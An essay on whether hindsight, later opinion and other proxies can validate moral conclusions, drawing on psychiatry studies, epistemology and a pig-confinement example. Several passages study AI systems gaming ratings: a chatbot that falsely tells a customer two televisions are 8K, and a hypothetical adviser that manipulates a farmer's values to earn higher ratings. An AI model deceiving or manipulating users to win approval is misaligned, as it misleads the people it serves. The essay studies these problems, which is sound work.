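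Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients, some of them voluntary, within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 patients changed their minds in the other direction. If patients had just been answering inconsistently, about as many should have switched each way.

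This supports part of Stone's theory, but the 64 patients included some who had entered voluntarily despite seeing no need to. Among the involuntary patients who had seen no need for hospital, 61% still saw none. Patients also showed little gratitude. They reported as much coercion as before and felt no better about being admitted. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar gap in South Africa, where two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. An organiser will therefore get different results from asking "Was it necessary?" and "Are you glad?"

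Two larger European projects recruited involuntary patients between 2003 and 2005 and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted any score above 5 as approval.

| Patients | Interviewed at the start | Interviewed again | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in 11 European countries, after one month | 2,326 | 1,809 | 55% |
| The same sites, after three months | 2,326 | 1,613 | 63% |
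| 22 English hospitals, after one year | 778 | 396 | 40% |

The lower English figure doesn't show that approval fades with time, because the patients were different. At the English site in the European project, 54% approved after three months. The figures also depend on the cut-off between approval and disapproval. Across all the sites, 37% of patients count as disapproving after three months, but that includes about 11% who chose the neutral midpoint.

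The missing patients cause much more uncertainty. The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients and reached 396 of them after a year, of whom about 158 approved. The true approval rate would be 10% if all the missing patients disapproved and 85% if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but missing answers can easily bias the result. In *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) interviewed 60 of 104 patients a second time. Gardner and colleagues point out that patients who had done well were more likely to be among the 60.

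Approval also varied widely between places. After three months it was 54% in east London and 86% in Naples, and patients in Naples still had more favourable views after the researchers allowed for differences in sex, diagnosis and living situation. Doctors in Naples may have made better decisions or treated patients more kindly. Their patients may also have been readier to approve of whatever doctors did. The survey can't separate these explanations. But how the hospital treated people seems to have mattered. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, 58% of patients whom staff had forcibly medicated approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others.

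It is often unclear what patients are comparing their admission with. Katsakou and colleagues found that some patients believed hospital had saved them from harm but thought a shorter voluntary stay, or help at home, might have been enough. Such a patient could rate admission highly compared with no treatment, or poorly compared with milder treatment. Likewise, people who have lived under a pig ban could think it better than doing nothing but worse than a subsidy for better barns.

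### Choices that create their own approval

Even complete and honest answers may be poor evidence. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks when it makes sense to choose something because you expect to be glad you did. When Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, she expected to be glad the next day if she worked, which seems an excellent reason to work. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also expect to love the child and be glad she had it. But Harman thinks she should wait, because her life would go much better if she had a child when she was older.

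The young mother may later be glad she had her child, even if she knows that waiting would have been better for her. Harman considers this gladness entirely reasonable, but it depends on a love that did not exist when the girl was deciding, so it gave her no reason to conceive.

Harman traces the error to the tempting principle that you should adopt a preference now if you expect it to be reasonable for you later, when you will be at least as well informed and as good a judge. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because we always aim to believe what is true, and the truth about a past event doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people change and come to love particular people.

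A moral realist could use this distinction to defend hindsight. "Confinement is wrong" is a belief, so a better-informed later self might be an authority on it, while a later self who is merely glad would not be. That is a good reason to ask people what they believe as well as how they feel, but attachments can influence beliefs too. Suppose a farmer keeps the stalls and hires two workers, who become the farmer's close friends and would lose their jobs under a ban. A neighbouring farmer switches to pens and grows fond of the sows. After five years, each may sincerely believe they made the right decision, partly because one has come to care about the workers and the other about the sows.

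The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied experiences that change a person's values in ways the person cannot foresee. In one of Paul's examples, you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they love their new lives and would never go back. Their approval is sincere and well informed, but it comes from people with the tastes of vampires. You might be just as sure that you had chosen well whether you became a vampire or stayed human. Paul suggests that you can decide based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like. That may be a sensible way to make a personal choice, but it would not show whether vampires are right about the ethics of drinking blood.

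Hindsight is a good guide in Harman's example because the evening really would go better if she worked, and that fact explains both her later gladness and her reason to work. Harman lists facts that would break this connection. The later gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. People with few options may also approve of their situation only because they have adjusted to it.

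### Two groups that each approve

Harman's fourteen-year-old would probably be glad of her choice whether she conceives now or waits. If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she did not conceive earlier. A survey of only young mothers would leave out the women who waited and are also glad.

An experiment can test for the problem by randomly assigning people to live by one of two contradictory conclusions for five years. For example, a country could ban stalls in half of its farming districts and permit them in the rest, then ask everyone which rule is right. Suppose 80% of people in each group endorse the rule they lived under. At least one of the conclusions is false, yet both groups endorse their own at the same rate, so the endorsements do not favour either conclusion.

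To separate the effect of the assignment from any general preference, the organiser can calculate the share of each group that favours A. The difference between the shares is the effect of living with A instead of B, and their average is the general preference when both assignments are weighted equally.

| Group A endorsing A | Group B endorsing B | Average share favouring A | Effect of assignment |
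|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 40 points |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0 points |

A survey of group A alone would show 80% approval in every row. The last row is much better evidence for A because it is the only one in which people who lived by B also conclude that A is right. Both groups might still share a prejudice they had before the experiment.

The middle row is harder to interpret, because the conclusion with more support may not be the better one. Harman gives a case where the worse choice would win more enthusiastic approval. Mary has four children and can only just support them. A fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it and be passionately glad she had it. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. Because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, she would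 approve more strongly of the choice she knows is unwise.

None of the psychiatric studies included a two-way test. Researchers interviewed people who had been admitted to hospital, but didn't ask similar patients whom doctors had sent home whether they were glad of that decision. Randomly admitting severely ill people would raise serious ethical problems, but researchers could compare patients on either side of a borderline decision, or patients who happened to see a stricter or more lenient doctor. If most of the people sent home also approved, the 63% approval after three months would be much weaker evidence that the admissions were right.

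### Defending an answer one never gave

The reasons people can usually give for approving of a past conclusion may not show that their approval is considered. In an experiment reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

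The questionnaire was designed to reverse two of the statements after participants had rated them. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering the new versions. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for example, but the rating was unchanged, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it.

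Participants missed about half of the reversals, even when asked about them afterwards, and 69% missed at least one. They noticed more often when they had held a strong opinion, but still missed nearly a third of the reversals where their original rating was a 1 or a 9. Three raters then read transcripts of the discussions without knowing the original answers. For 53% of the participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view on at least one statement.

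The researchers call this effect choice blindness, and it can also influence later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies in which people came to like a rejected option more after an experimenter had secretly presented it as their choice.

A conversation in a park is very different from five years under a new law, and a farmer would notice if someone replaced the pens with stalls. The result matters more for conclusions that people reached in a discussion and never acted on. If an organiser tells participants, "Last year you concluded that confinement is wrong", and asks whether they still agree, people who had concluded the opposite may say yes and argue fluently for it. The organiser could avoid this by asking before showing anyone their old answer. They could also measure the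 effect by giving a few volunteers a false reminder and explaining it fully afterwards. If 80% endorsed their real view and 60% endorsed the false one, most of the apparent endorsement would come from the reminder.

### A television with the wrong resolution

Hindsight works much better when a person has a definite goal and later finds out whether they achieved it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in AI systems trained to advise customers. Developers often train such systems on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can then earn high ratings by making customers too optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, although none did.

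The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating:

1. The chatbot talks to a customer, and the customer decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K.
3. The customer rates the conversation in the light of that result.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce conversations that get higher ratings.

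During training, another language model played the customers. The researchers then tested two versions of a small chatbot with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, talked to one of the chatbots and chose whether to buy. The researchers scored how well the choice turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $500 scored 0.5.

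| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

One of the two chatbots led to much worse decisions, but people's immediate ratings of the two were almost the same and differed clearly only later. This is good evidence that hindsight can reveal people's mistaken predictions about their own purchases. The study used a version of Llama 3, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

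Customers who did not buy a television learned nothing more, so they could not discover that they had missed a good one. Feedback on ethical conclusions can be one-sided in the same way. People living under a ban learn what the ban is like, but they can only imagine how the same five years would have gone without it.

### When the adviser changes the standard

Liang and colleagues explain mathematically why hindsight helps. The value of an outcome to a customer is a sum of rewards r(s, a; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is what the customer does, and θ stands for the customer's preferences. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about s, and the chatbot can distort that belief. A hindsight rating uses a simulated s that does not depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating. This holds even if the simulation contains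 errors.

The argument assumes θ is fixed. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the researchers told people what to look for, but an adviser on an ethical question may influence θ. Suppose a farmer's satisfaction is profit minus c times the harm to the sows, where c is how much the farmer cares about harm. Stalls bring a profit of 10 and a harm of 10, while pens bring a profit of 6 and a harm of 2.

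| How much the farmer cares (c) | Satisfaction with stalls | Satisfaction with pens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 5.8 |

A farmer with c at 0.8 will be happier with pens and will rate an honest adviser 4.4. An adviser who first lowers c to 0.1 by persuading the farmer to care less, and then recommends stalls, will get a 9. The farmer has seen every ulcer and has no false beliefs about the results, so asking again after another five years would not reveal anything wrong. A system trained on such ratings would learn to make its clients easier to satisfy.

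The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a test for this kind of influence in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse. Under these conditions, people have all the relevant information and enough time to think. The test doesn't require deciding what an AI system intends. It also covers true but misleading statements, as when a car maker mentions its safety award but omits that a competitor won a more credible one.

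Researchers must be able to produce Tarsney's informed person, at least approximately, and observe what that person concludes, which they can't do with an ideal deliberator. Suppose a farmer gives a probability of 0.5 that stalls are acceptable, and 0.8 after talking to an adviser. If similar farmers who have studied both sides for a week give 0.3, the conversation increased the farmer's distance from the informed view from 0.2 to 0.5, so it counts as deceptive. If they give 0.9, it moved the farmer closer. The comparison farmers should not have talked to the adviser, since a week of study might not undo the adviser's influence.

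Tarsney avoids judging which values are correct, because an AI system that steered people towards the "right" values would in practice promote those of its developers or regulators. The test therefore detects unwelcome influence rather than moral error. If a slaveholder in 1850 would have chosen, with full information and plenty of time, to keep his slaves, the test would classify a speech that moved him to free them as manipulative.

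### A better follow-up study

An organiser who wants to learn as much as possible from hindsight can start with the two-way test in the farming districts and add several safeguards.

One option is to have the districts swap rules after five years, so that everyone experiences both. Suppose that 70% of people who had stalls first and the ban second prefer the ban, while 60% of those who had them in the opposite order prefer stalls. Both groups lean towards the rule they experienced most recently. Giving the two orders equal weight, 55% prefer the ban, a much smaller majority than the 70% in the first group. Swapping is impossible for choices like having a child, and it doesn't help if the first rule has permanently changed people's values.

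The organiser can also tell people how the campaign persuaded them. If residents approved of the ban after a campaign, the organiser could tell a random half of them that the campaigners had tested a hundred slogans and picked the one that made people feel most guilty. If approval were 80% among those who were not told and 50% among those who were, much of the support would depend on not knowing. But some people might turn against the ban just out of annoyance, so the organiser should check whether news of an equally manipulative campaign for stalls lowers support for stalls by as much.

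Blind raters can reduce bias in interpreting the answers. As in the Swedish experiment, they would read transcripts with clues to the speaker's group removed. The raters could then record whether speakers justified their approval by the condition of the sows, friendships with workers or the price of pork, without being harsher on the side they disagreed with. Asking people about somebody else's case can also create some distance. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, asked nine patients with schizophrenia how they would respond to a person in the condition described in their own hospital records.

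The organiser must also count everyone who started. Suppose there are 1,000 farmers in each group. Under the ban, 300 give up farming and can't be found, and 560 of the remaining 700 approve of the ban. In the districts with stalls, only 50 do, and 760 of the remaining 950 approve of stalls. Approval among those who stayed is 80% in both groups, but only 56% of those who started under the ban and 76% of those who started with stalls are known to approve. Depending on what the missing farmers think, the true rate is between 56% and 86% for the ban and between 76% and 81% for stalls. Some decisions also kill people who would have condemned those decisions, and no follow-up can recover their answers.

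Finally, people can write down their expectations before the experiment begins. A farmer might predict that sows in groups will fight constantly, that income will fall by a fifth and that the work will be miserable. Five years later, the organiser can compare each prediction with what happened, and the farmer's new attachments will have little effect on the comparison. If the farmer opposed the ban because of these predictions and all of them were wrong, the farmer learns that those reasons for opposing it were mistaken.

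A neighbour may have predicted everything correctly and still opposed the ban because the sows' comfort did not seem worth the money. If that neighbour now supports the ban, the change needs an explanation other than a corrected prediction. Over five years with the sows, the neighbour may have noticed something that always mattered, or may have formed an attachment like those in Harman's examples.

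## Is the circularity in these substitutes fatal?

Whether the neighbour noticed something important or just grew attached to the sows is partly an ethical question, because the answer depends on what is important. Whoever answers it will use their own moral judgment, which hindsight was supposed to check. The other substitutes have a similar weakness. An organiser who trusts the public of 2076, chooses a welfare measure or describes an ideal deliberator relies on a bridge premise, and the main reason for accepting that premise is the organiser's own moral judgment.

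This is a form of epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. People depend on their eyes and memories in much the same way, so the circularity may be less damning than it sounds.

### Three problems with different remedies

"Circular" can refer to three faults in a substitute. One is that the bridge premise depends on the judgment being tested. For example, an organiser might trust later opinion because past changes of opinion look like improvements by today's standards.

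Another fault is choosing judges by the views they already hold. Suppose adults are evenly divided about confining animals, and the organiser admits only those who show "proper concern for animals" on a questionnaire. If 90% of opponents and 10% of defenders pass, the panel will have nine opponents for every defender before anyone has heard an argument.

The third is contamination. Carlsmith imagines an advanced AI system that is about to ask people whether some way of influencing them is manipulative. It can predict how their answer will change with the wording of the question. The system can't avoid influencing the answer, because it has to choose some wording. An adviser who asks a farmer about stalls may have the same power on a smaller scale.

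The organiser can reduce the last two faults with ordinary precautions, such as drawing judges by lottery and keeping a comparison group away from the adviser. Researchers can check whether these precautions worked without settling the ethical dispute. But no procedure can remove moral judgment from the bridge premise, because somebody has to decide who is eligible for the lottery and what the judges' verdict would show.

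### Nobody can test eyesight without using it

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record, but checking the beliefs also requires perception. If one person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another has to look to confirm it. Even if many such checks found that 97% of the beliefs were true, they would all rely on the second person's eyes. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs.

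Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception helps people make successful predictions, but they have to look to see whether a prediction came true. Different observers usually agree, but they have to hear or read one another's reports to find that out.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. Memory and induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, are plausibly basic. For example, induction's past success supports its future reliability only for someone who already trusts induction. Moral judgment also seems basic, since anyone who compiles a track record of moral judgments has to judge which of them were true.

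Alston argues that a circular track-record argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what they seem to see unless they have a strong reason to doubt it, even if they have never asked whether their eyesight is reliable. They can then justifiably accept each observation, such as seeing a goldfinch, and infer from the whole record that eyesight is reliable. The argument won't persuade someone who really doubts their eyesight, because they will doubt the observations too. It also leaves some premises undefended, but Alston thinks every argument for a belief does, since nobody can defend every premise they use.

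A critic who rejects a substitute only because its bridge premise relies on moral judgment is therefore setting a standard that even eyesight can't meet. But almost any method could be defended this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston admits that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a track record compiled by gazing can show that it is. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such arguments to asking a man whether he is honest. The defence shows that circularity alone doesn't refute a substitute, but it gives no reason to trust one.

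### Starting from a test or from cases

Ancient sceptics turned this difficulty into a general argument, now called the problem of the criterion. To know which beliefs are true, people need a reliable test, but to know that a test is reliable, they must already know that some beliefs are true. The twentieth-century American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished three responses: scepticism, methodism and particularism (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Roderick M. Chisholm*).

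A sceptic concludes that nobody knows whether confining pigs is wrong. A methodist starts with a test, such as whether a claim survives a century of deliberation, and accepts the result. A particularist starts with cases, such as the wrongness of slavery, and rejects any test that gets them wrong.

The methodist would have to accept slavery if it passed the test, and has trouble explaining why this test is better than another. The particularist can protect a prejudice, since someone who is certain that stalls are acceptable can reject every test that implies otherwise.

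Many moral philosophers combine the two approaches through reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Someone who trusts long deliberation and also approves of stalls could end up abandoning either view. Adjusting both is less dogmatic than holding one fixed, but people who start with different judgments may still finish with different ones.

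### A fuel gauge that always passes

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a kind of circular reasoning that seems plainly worthless, using an example retold in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013). Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to check the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she notes that it was right again. After ten days she has recorded no errors and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

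Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and reasoning are all reliable, so the theory seems to imply that her conclusion is justified. Yet a broken gauge would also have scored ten out of ten. Anyone who grades old moral disputes by later opinion, and then praises later opinion for its track record, repeats Roxanne's procedure.

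Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, traces the fault to a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows in advance that the investigation will produce no evidence against it and will end up justifying it if it is true. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would not allow such investigations, apart from a few odd cases involving memory loss and the like.

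He gives the example of a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him, on pain of death, to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them, because a jester with no conquests would have told similar ones. An organiser who hears only from judges chosen for their hostility to stalls is in the same position.

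Some circular checks provide a little information. Barnett describes Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. All knights and all knaves would say this, but only half the fools would. If the three types are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%. The chance that he is a knave also rises to 40%, so the answer helps Raymond rule out a fool but not a knave.

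In the same way, comparing two panels' verdicts on the pigs can expose random errors but not a shared prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that randomly unreliable vision would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, but systematically unreliable vision might not.

Barnett thinks Roxanne went wrong earlier than most people suppose, when she believed the tank was full without any reason to trust the gauge. If he is right, the organiser can't use later opinion to answer the question about pigs and avoid the problem just by making no claims about that opinion's reliability.

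### Where moral judgment is worse off than eyesight

Roxanne's test could not have shown that her gauge was wrong, but ordinary experience can show that eyesight is wrong. Someone may expect a goldfinch and see a sparrow, or reach for a cup and find nothing there. As Alston says, people need perception to notice these failures. But nothing guaranteed that sight and touch would agree, and if they had constantly conflicted, people would have had reason to distrust both.

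People's moral judgments can surprise them too. Someone may visit a pig farm expecting to feel nothing and come away appalled, or may realise that their own principle about dogs implies that keeping pigs in stalls is wrong. Such surprises show that moral judgment is more than wishful thinking, but not that it responds to moral facts, since a phobia can also surprise the person who has it.

The comparison is weakest on predictions. If two people disagree about whether a dark shape in a barn is a sow or a sack, they can walk over and touch it, and both will accept the result. Induction can also fail publicly. Europeans who had seen only white swans learned when they reached Australia that they had generalised too far. But a defender and an opponent of confinement who agree on the facts make the same predictions, so nothing they see in the barn can settle their dispute.

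People also can't realistically stop using their eyes. Alston once argued from this that it is practically rational to keep trusting basic sources of belief, though he later gave up the argument. The argument could apply to moral judgment in general, because a farmer has to choose some way to house the sows. It does not apply to a betting market or a poll in 2076, which people can easily do without. A new proxy therefore needs better support than the observation that all justification is circular in the end.

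### If moral truth does not depend on the judges

A realist can count a proxy as evidence only if moral opinion is connected to moral facts, and evolutionary debunking arguments challenge that connection. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains these arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection worked like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

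This directly threatens Alston's defence of circular arguments, which allowed people to trust a source only while they had no strong reason to doubt it. Someone who has reason to think their colour vision is faulty can't remove the doubt by looking at more colours. Similarly, if evolution has cut the connection between moral opinion and moral truth, more polls won't restore it. In the earlier formula for using a forecast of moral opinion, r and s would be equal, so the claim about pigs would be equally likely to be true whether the people of 2076 accepted or rejected it.

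Replacing the poll with another test doesn't help, because choosing a test is also a normative judgment. Dale and Saad point out that an argument against all normative judgments would apply to that choice too.

Some realists reply that similar reasoning would debunk far too many other beliefs. Others say that evolution gave people a general ability to reason, and that this ability may work in ethics as it does in mathematics, where people have proved theorems that were no help to their ancestors. That is a reasonable hope, although ethics has no check as good as a mathematical proof. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial. A realist who is unsure whether these arguments succeed should give the proxies less weight without dismissing them.

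Narrower debunking arguments could even improve a proxy. Jaquet (2022) argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, and that the resulting beliefs are unjustified. If so, an organiser has a reason to correct for the judges' preference for humans, which would give the sows' suffering more weight. But deciding which tribal feelings to correct for and which to keep again requires moral judgment. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to accept such arguments might go on to discard justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

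### If moral truth depends on the judges

On a response-dependent view, the right judges don't have to detect an independent fact, so debunking arguments lose much of their force. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. If we had evolved different attitudes, we would have had different table manners, but nobody concludes that we are mistaken about our own.

The organiser still has to say which people and conditions are right. Carlsmith considers whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable, and thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the question. People may still want to extend them in a way that is in some sense their own, but they may not know what that way is, and it may differ from person to person.

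Suppose 70% of judges who had spent a week in the barns would condemn confinement, but only 30% of those who had also worked for a year in a slaughterhouse would. A realist can treat both groups' verdicts as evidence and ask which group is more reliable. On a response-dependent view, we can't ask this until we have fixed the conditions for judging, because those conditions determine what the judges would be reliable about. Polling either group can't show which conditions to use. As with ideal deliberators, conditions that both sides accept in advance may not settle the dispute, and more demanding conditions may presuppose the answer.

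Contamination can also do more damage on this view. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by most adults", a meat company could make confinement acceptable by paying for enough advertising. For a realist, the company could only make it look acceptable. A more careful response-dependent view would exclude opinions produced by advertising, and perhaps also those produced by campaigns against the company.

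The view that moral truth depends on judges doesn't completely escape debunking either. Its supporters usually think this dependence holds whatever anyone thinks about it, and a debunker can ask how they know that. Evidence about evolution could also affect the choice of judges or procedure. For example, an organiser might exclude people whose views rest on hostility to outsiders, or might learn that a voting rule seems fair only because similar rules once helped small groups survive.

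### What agreement among the substitutes is worth

An organiser might hope that the substitutes would correct one another's faults. Suppose forecasts of later opinion, futarchy, long reflection and hindsight endorsement all support the claim that confinement is seriously wrong. (This ignores the fact that two of them evaluate a ban rather than the claim itself.) Suppose each had a 75% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Each signal then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by three. If the four are independent given whether the claim is true, together they raise even odds to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

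If all four signals repeat one source, such as a book that everyone has read, they count as a single signal and the odds are only 3 to 1. If the four share a prejudice that would have produced the same verdict whether or not the claim was true, the odds stay even.

In practice the organiser won't know whether the signals share a source. Let c be the chance that all four do, and suppose they are otherwise independent. When all four favour the claim, the odds that it is true are

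[0.75c + 0.75⁴(1 − c)] / [0.25c + 0.25⁴(1 − c)]

| Chance of a shared source (c) | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81 to 1 |
| 1% | 50 to 1 |
| 10% | 13 to 1 |
| 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

A 10% chance that the four signals share a source removes most of the benefit of having four. If the claim is false, four independent signals will all support it in 1 of 256 cases, but four signals with a shared source will all support it in 1 of 4. Even an unlikely shared source can therefore account for most of the cases in which all four are wrong together.

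The organiser can't measure c just by counting how often the substitutes agree, because frequent agreement could mean either that they are accurate or that they often share a source. Four independent substitutes that are each right 95% of the time will be unanimous on about 81% of questions. Four that are each right only 75% of the time will be unanimous just as often if they share a source on nearly three quarters of the questions.

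It is more useful to ask how each pair could go wrong together.

| Pair | How both could make the same mistake |
|---|---|
| Later opinion and futarchy | If later voters set the weight on animals, both depend on the same future attitudes. |
| Later opinion and long reflection | The public of 2076 may have learned its views from the people who took part in the reflection. |
| Later opinion and hindsight | People who grew up under a ban may approve of it in both surveys because they are used to it. |
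| Futarchy and long reflection | Voters and deliberators may share the assumptions of one culture about animals. |
| Futarchy and hindsight | The same citizens may choose the welfare measure and later judge the ban. |
| Long reflection and hindsight | Both groups may favour humans, or be reluctant to give up cheap pork. |

Long reflection and hindsight are probably the pair closest to being independent, provided the organiser uses different countries and keeps the groups from hearing each other's results. Their typical errors have different causes. The order in which people hear the arguments can mislead those who deliberate for years, while attachments can mislead those who live with a decision. Later opinion and a futarchy that uses later voters' values are probably the least independent pair, because both rely on nearly the same people answering nearly the same question.

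Two fully independent signals of this strength would give odds of 9 to 1. Because the four substitutes overlap so much, that may be a more realistic upper limit for their combined odds than 81 to 1. Even the best pair relies entirely on human judges, who have no experience of living as a sow.

### Which circles let a claim fail

Titelbaum's idea suggests a test that an organiser can apply before collecting any verdicts. The organiser names a result that would count against the claim and checks that it could happen. A poll of randomly chosen adults in 2076 passes if the organiser has fixed the question and the bridge premise in advance. The organiser used today's moral judgment to choose the premise, but the respondents could still say that confinement is acceptable, and the claim would then lose support. The poll cannot count against the bridge premise itself, because no answer about pigs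 would show that the people of 2076 are poor judges.

A view can also fail when it is checked against a person's other moral judgments, unless all those judgments contain the same mistake. It cannot fail if the organiser admits only judges who already hold it, or rewrites the description of an ideal deliberator after every unwelcome verdict.

An adviser who can keep trying also comes close to running a no-lose investigation. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of winning approval under any one wording. If the adviser tries ten wordings on ten separate panels and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

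Contamination is often only partial. If judges approve a claim 75% of the time when it is true and 25% when it is false, and a campaign for the claim reverses half of the verdicts that would have gone against it, they will approve it 87.5% of the time when it is true and 62.5% when it is false. An approval then favours the claim by 1.4 to 1, down from 3 to 1. A rejection still counts against the claim by 3 to 1, because its probability is 12.5% if the claim is true and 37.5% if it is false. So if pork producers spend years courting the judges and the judges condemn confinement anyway, the verdict is as strong evidence as it would have been without the campaign, provided that such campaigns work equally well for true and false claims.

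## Can a substitute be tested on questions whose answers are known?

We can check the answers that a panel, a market or an AI system gives about arithmetic or next month's pork price. A good record on such questions might be a reason to trust the same source on ethical questions, such as the one about the pigs, whose answers nobody can look up.

### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

The most ambitious plan of this kind comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog describes it in three steps:

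1. Developers train several superintelligent AI systems on different "epistemic constitutions", which are sets of rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple general theories.
2. Researchers see which systems do best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. They put ethical questions to the winners and trust the answers, perhaps blending several winners to dilute the quirks of each.

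In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman gave an example of how much a single rule can matter. He said that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results, and these studies replicate about as well as they should. Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, since a huge rulebook could just list the answers to the test. He would also train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules can stop it.

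Ethical questions are harder than most checkable ones because the evidence is rarely decisive. Shulman therefore suggests very hard tests, such as giving a system only what people knew in 1900 and asking it to predict quantum mechanics. There are few tests like this, and they overlap, so a system that researchers have corrected about quantum mechanics has already learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

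The substitutes that do best on such questions would probably improve the factual and logical parts of ethical disputes. Shulman recalls people who wanted to bar women from a profession on the grounds that women did not want to enter it. If that were true, the bar would be pointless. A careful reasoner with any values would reject that argument, and would also reject a defence of sow stalls based on a false claim about what sows feel.

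### Two systems with the same record

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the plan might fail if good ethics depends on the right starting intuitions. Suppose two systems follow the same rules and do equally well in mathematics and forecasting, but one weights harm to a pig at 0.3 of an equal harm to a person and the other weights it at 0.05. In the futarchy example, a ban on confinement was worthwhile only if this weight was above one sixth, so the first system supports the ban and the second opposes it. No test in mathematics or forecasting can tell the two systems apart, because the weight doesn't affect any of the answers.

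Bentham's Bulldog replies that many human intuitions go wrong because of biases, such as our failure to grasp large numbers, and that a superintelligence would presumably lack them. Grasping large numbers would correct the error of being upset by one suffering sow but unmoved by a million. But a system can count a million sows correctly and still discount the harm to each by 95%.

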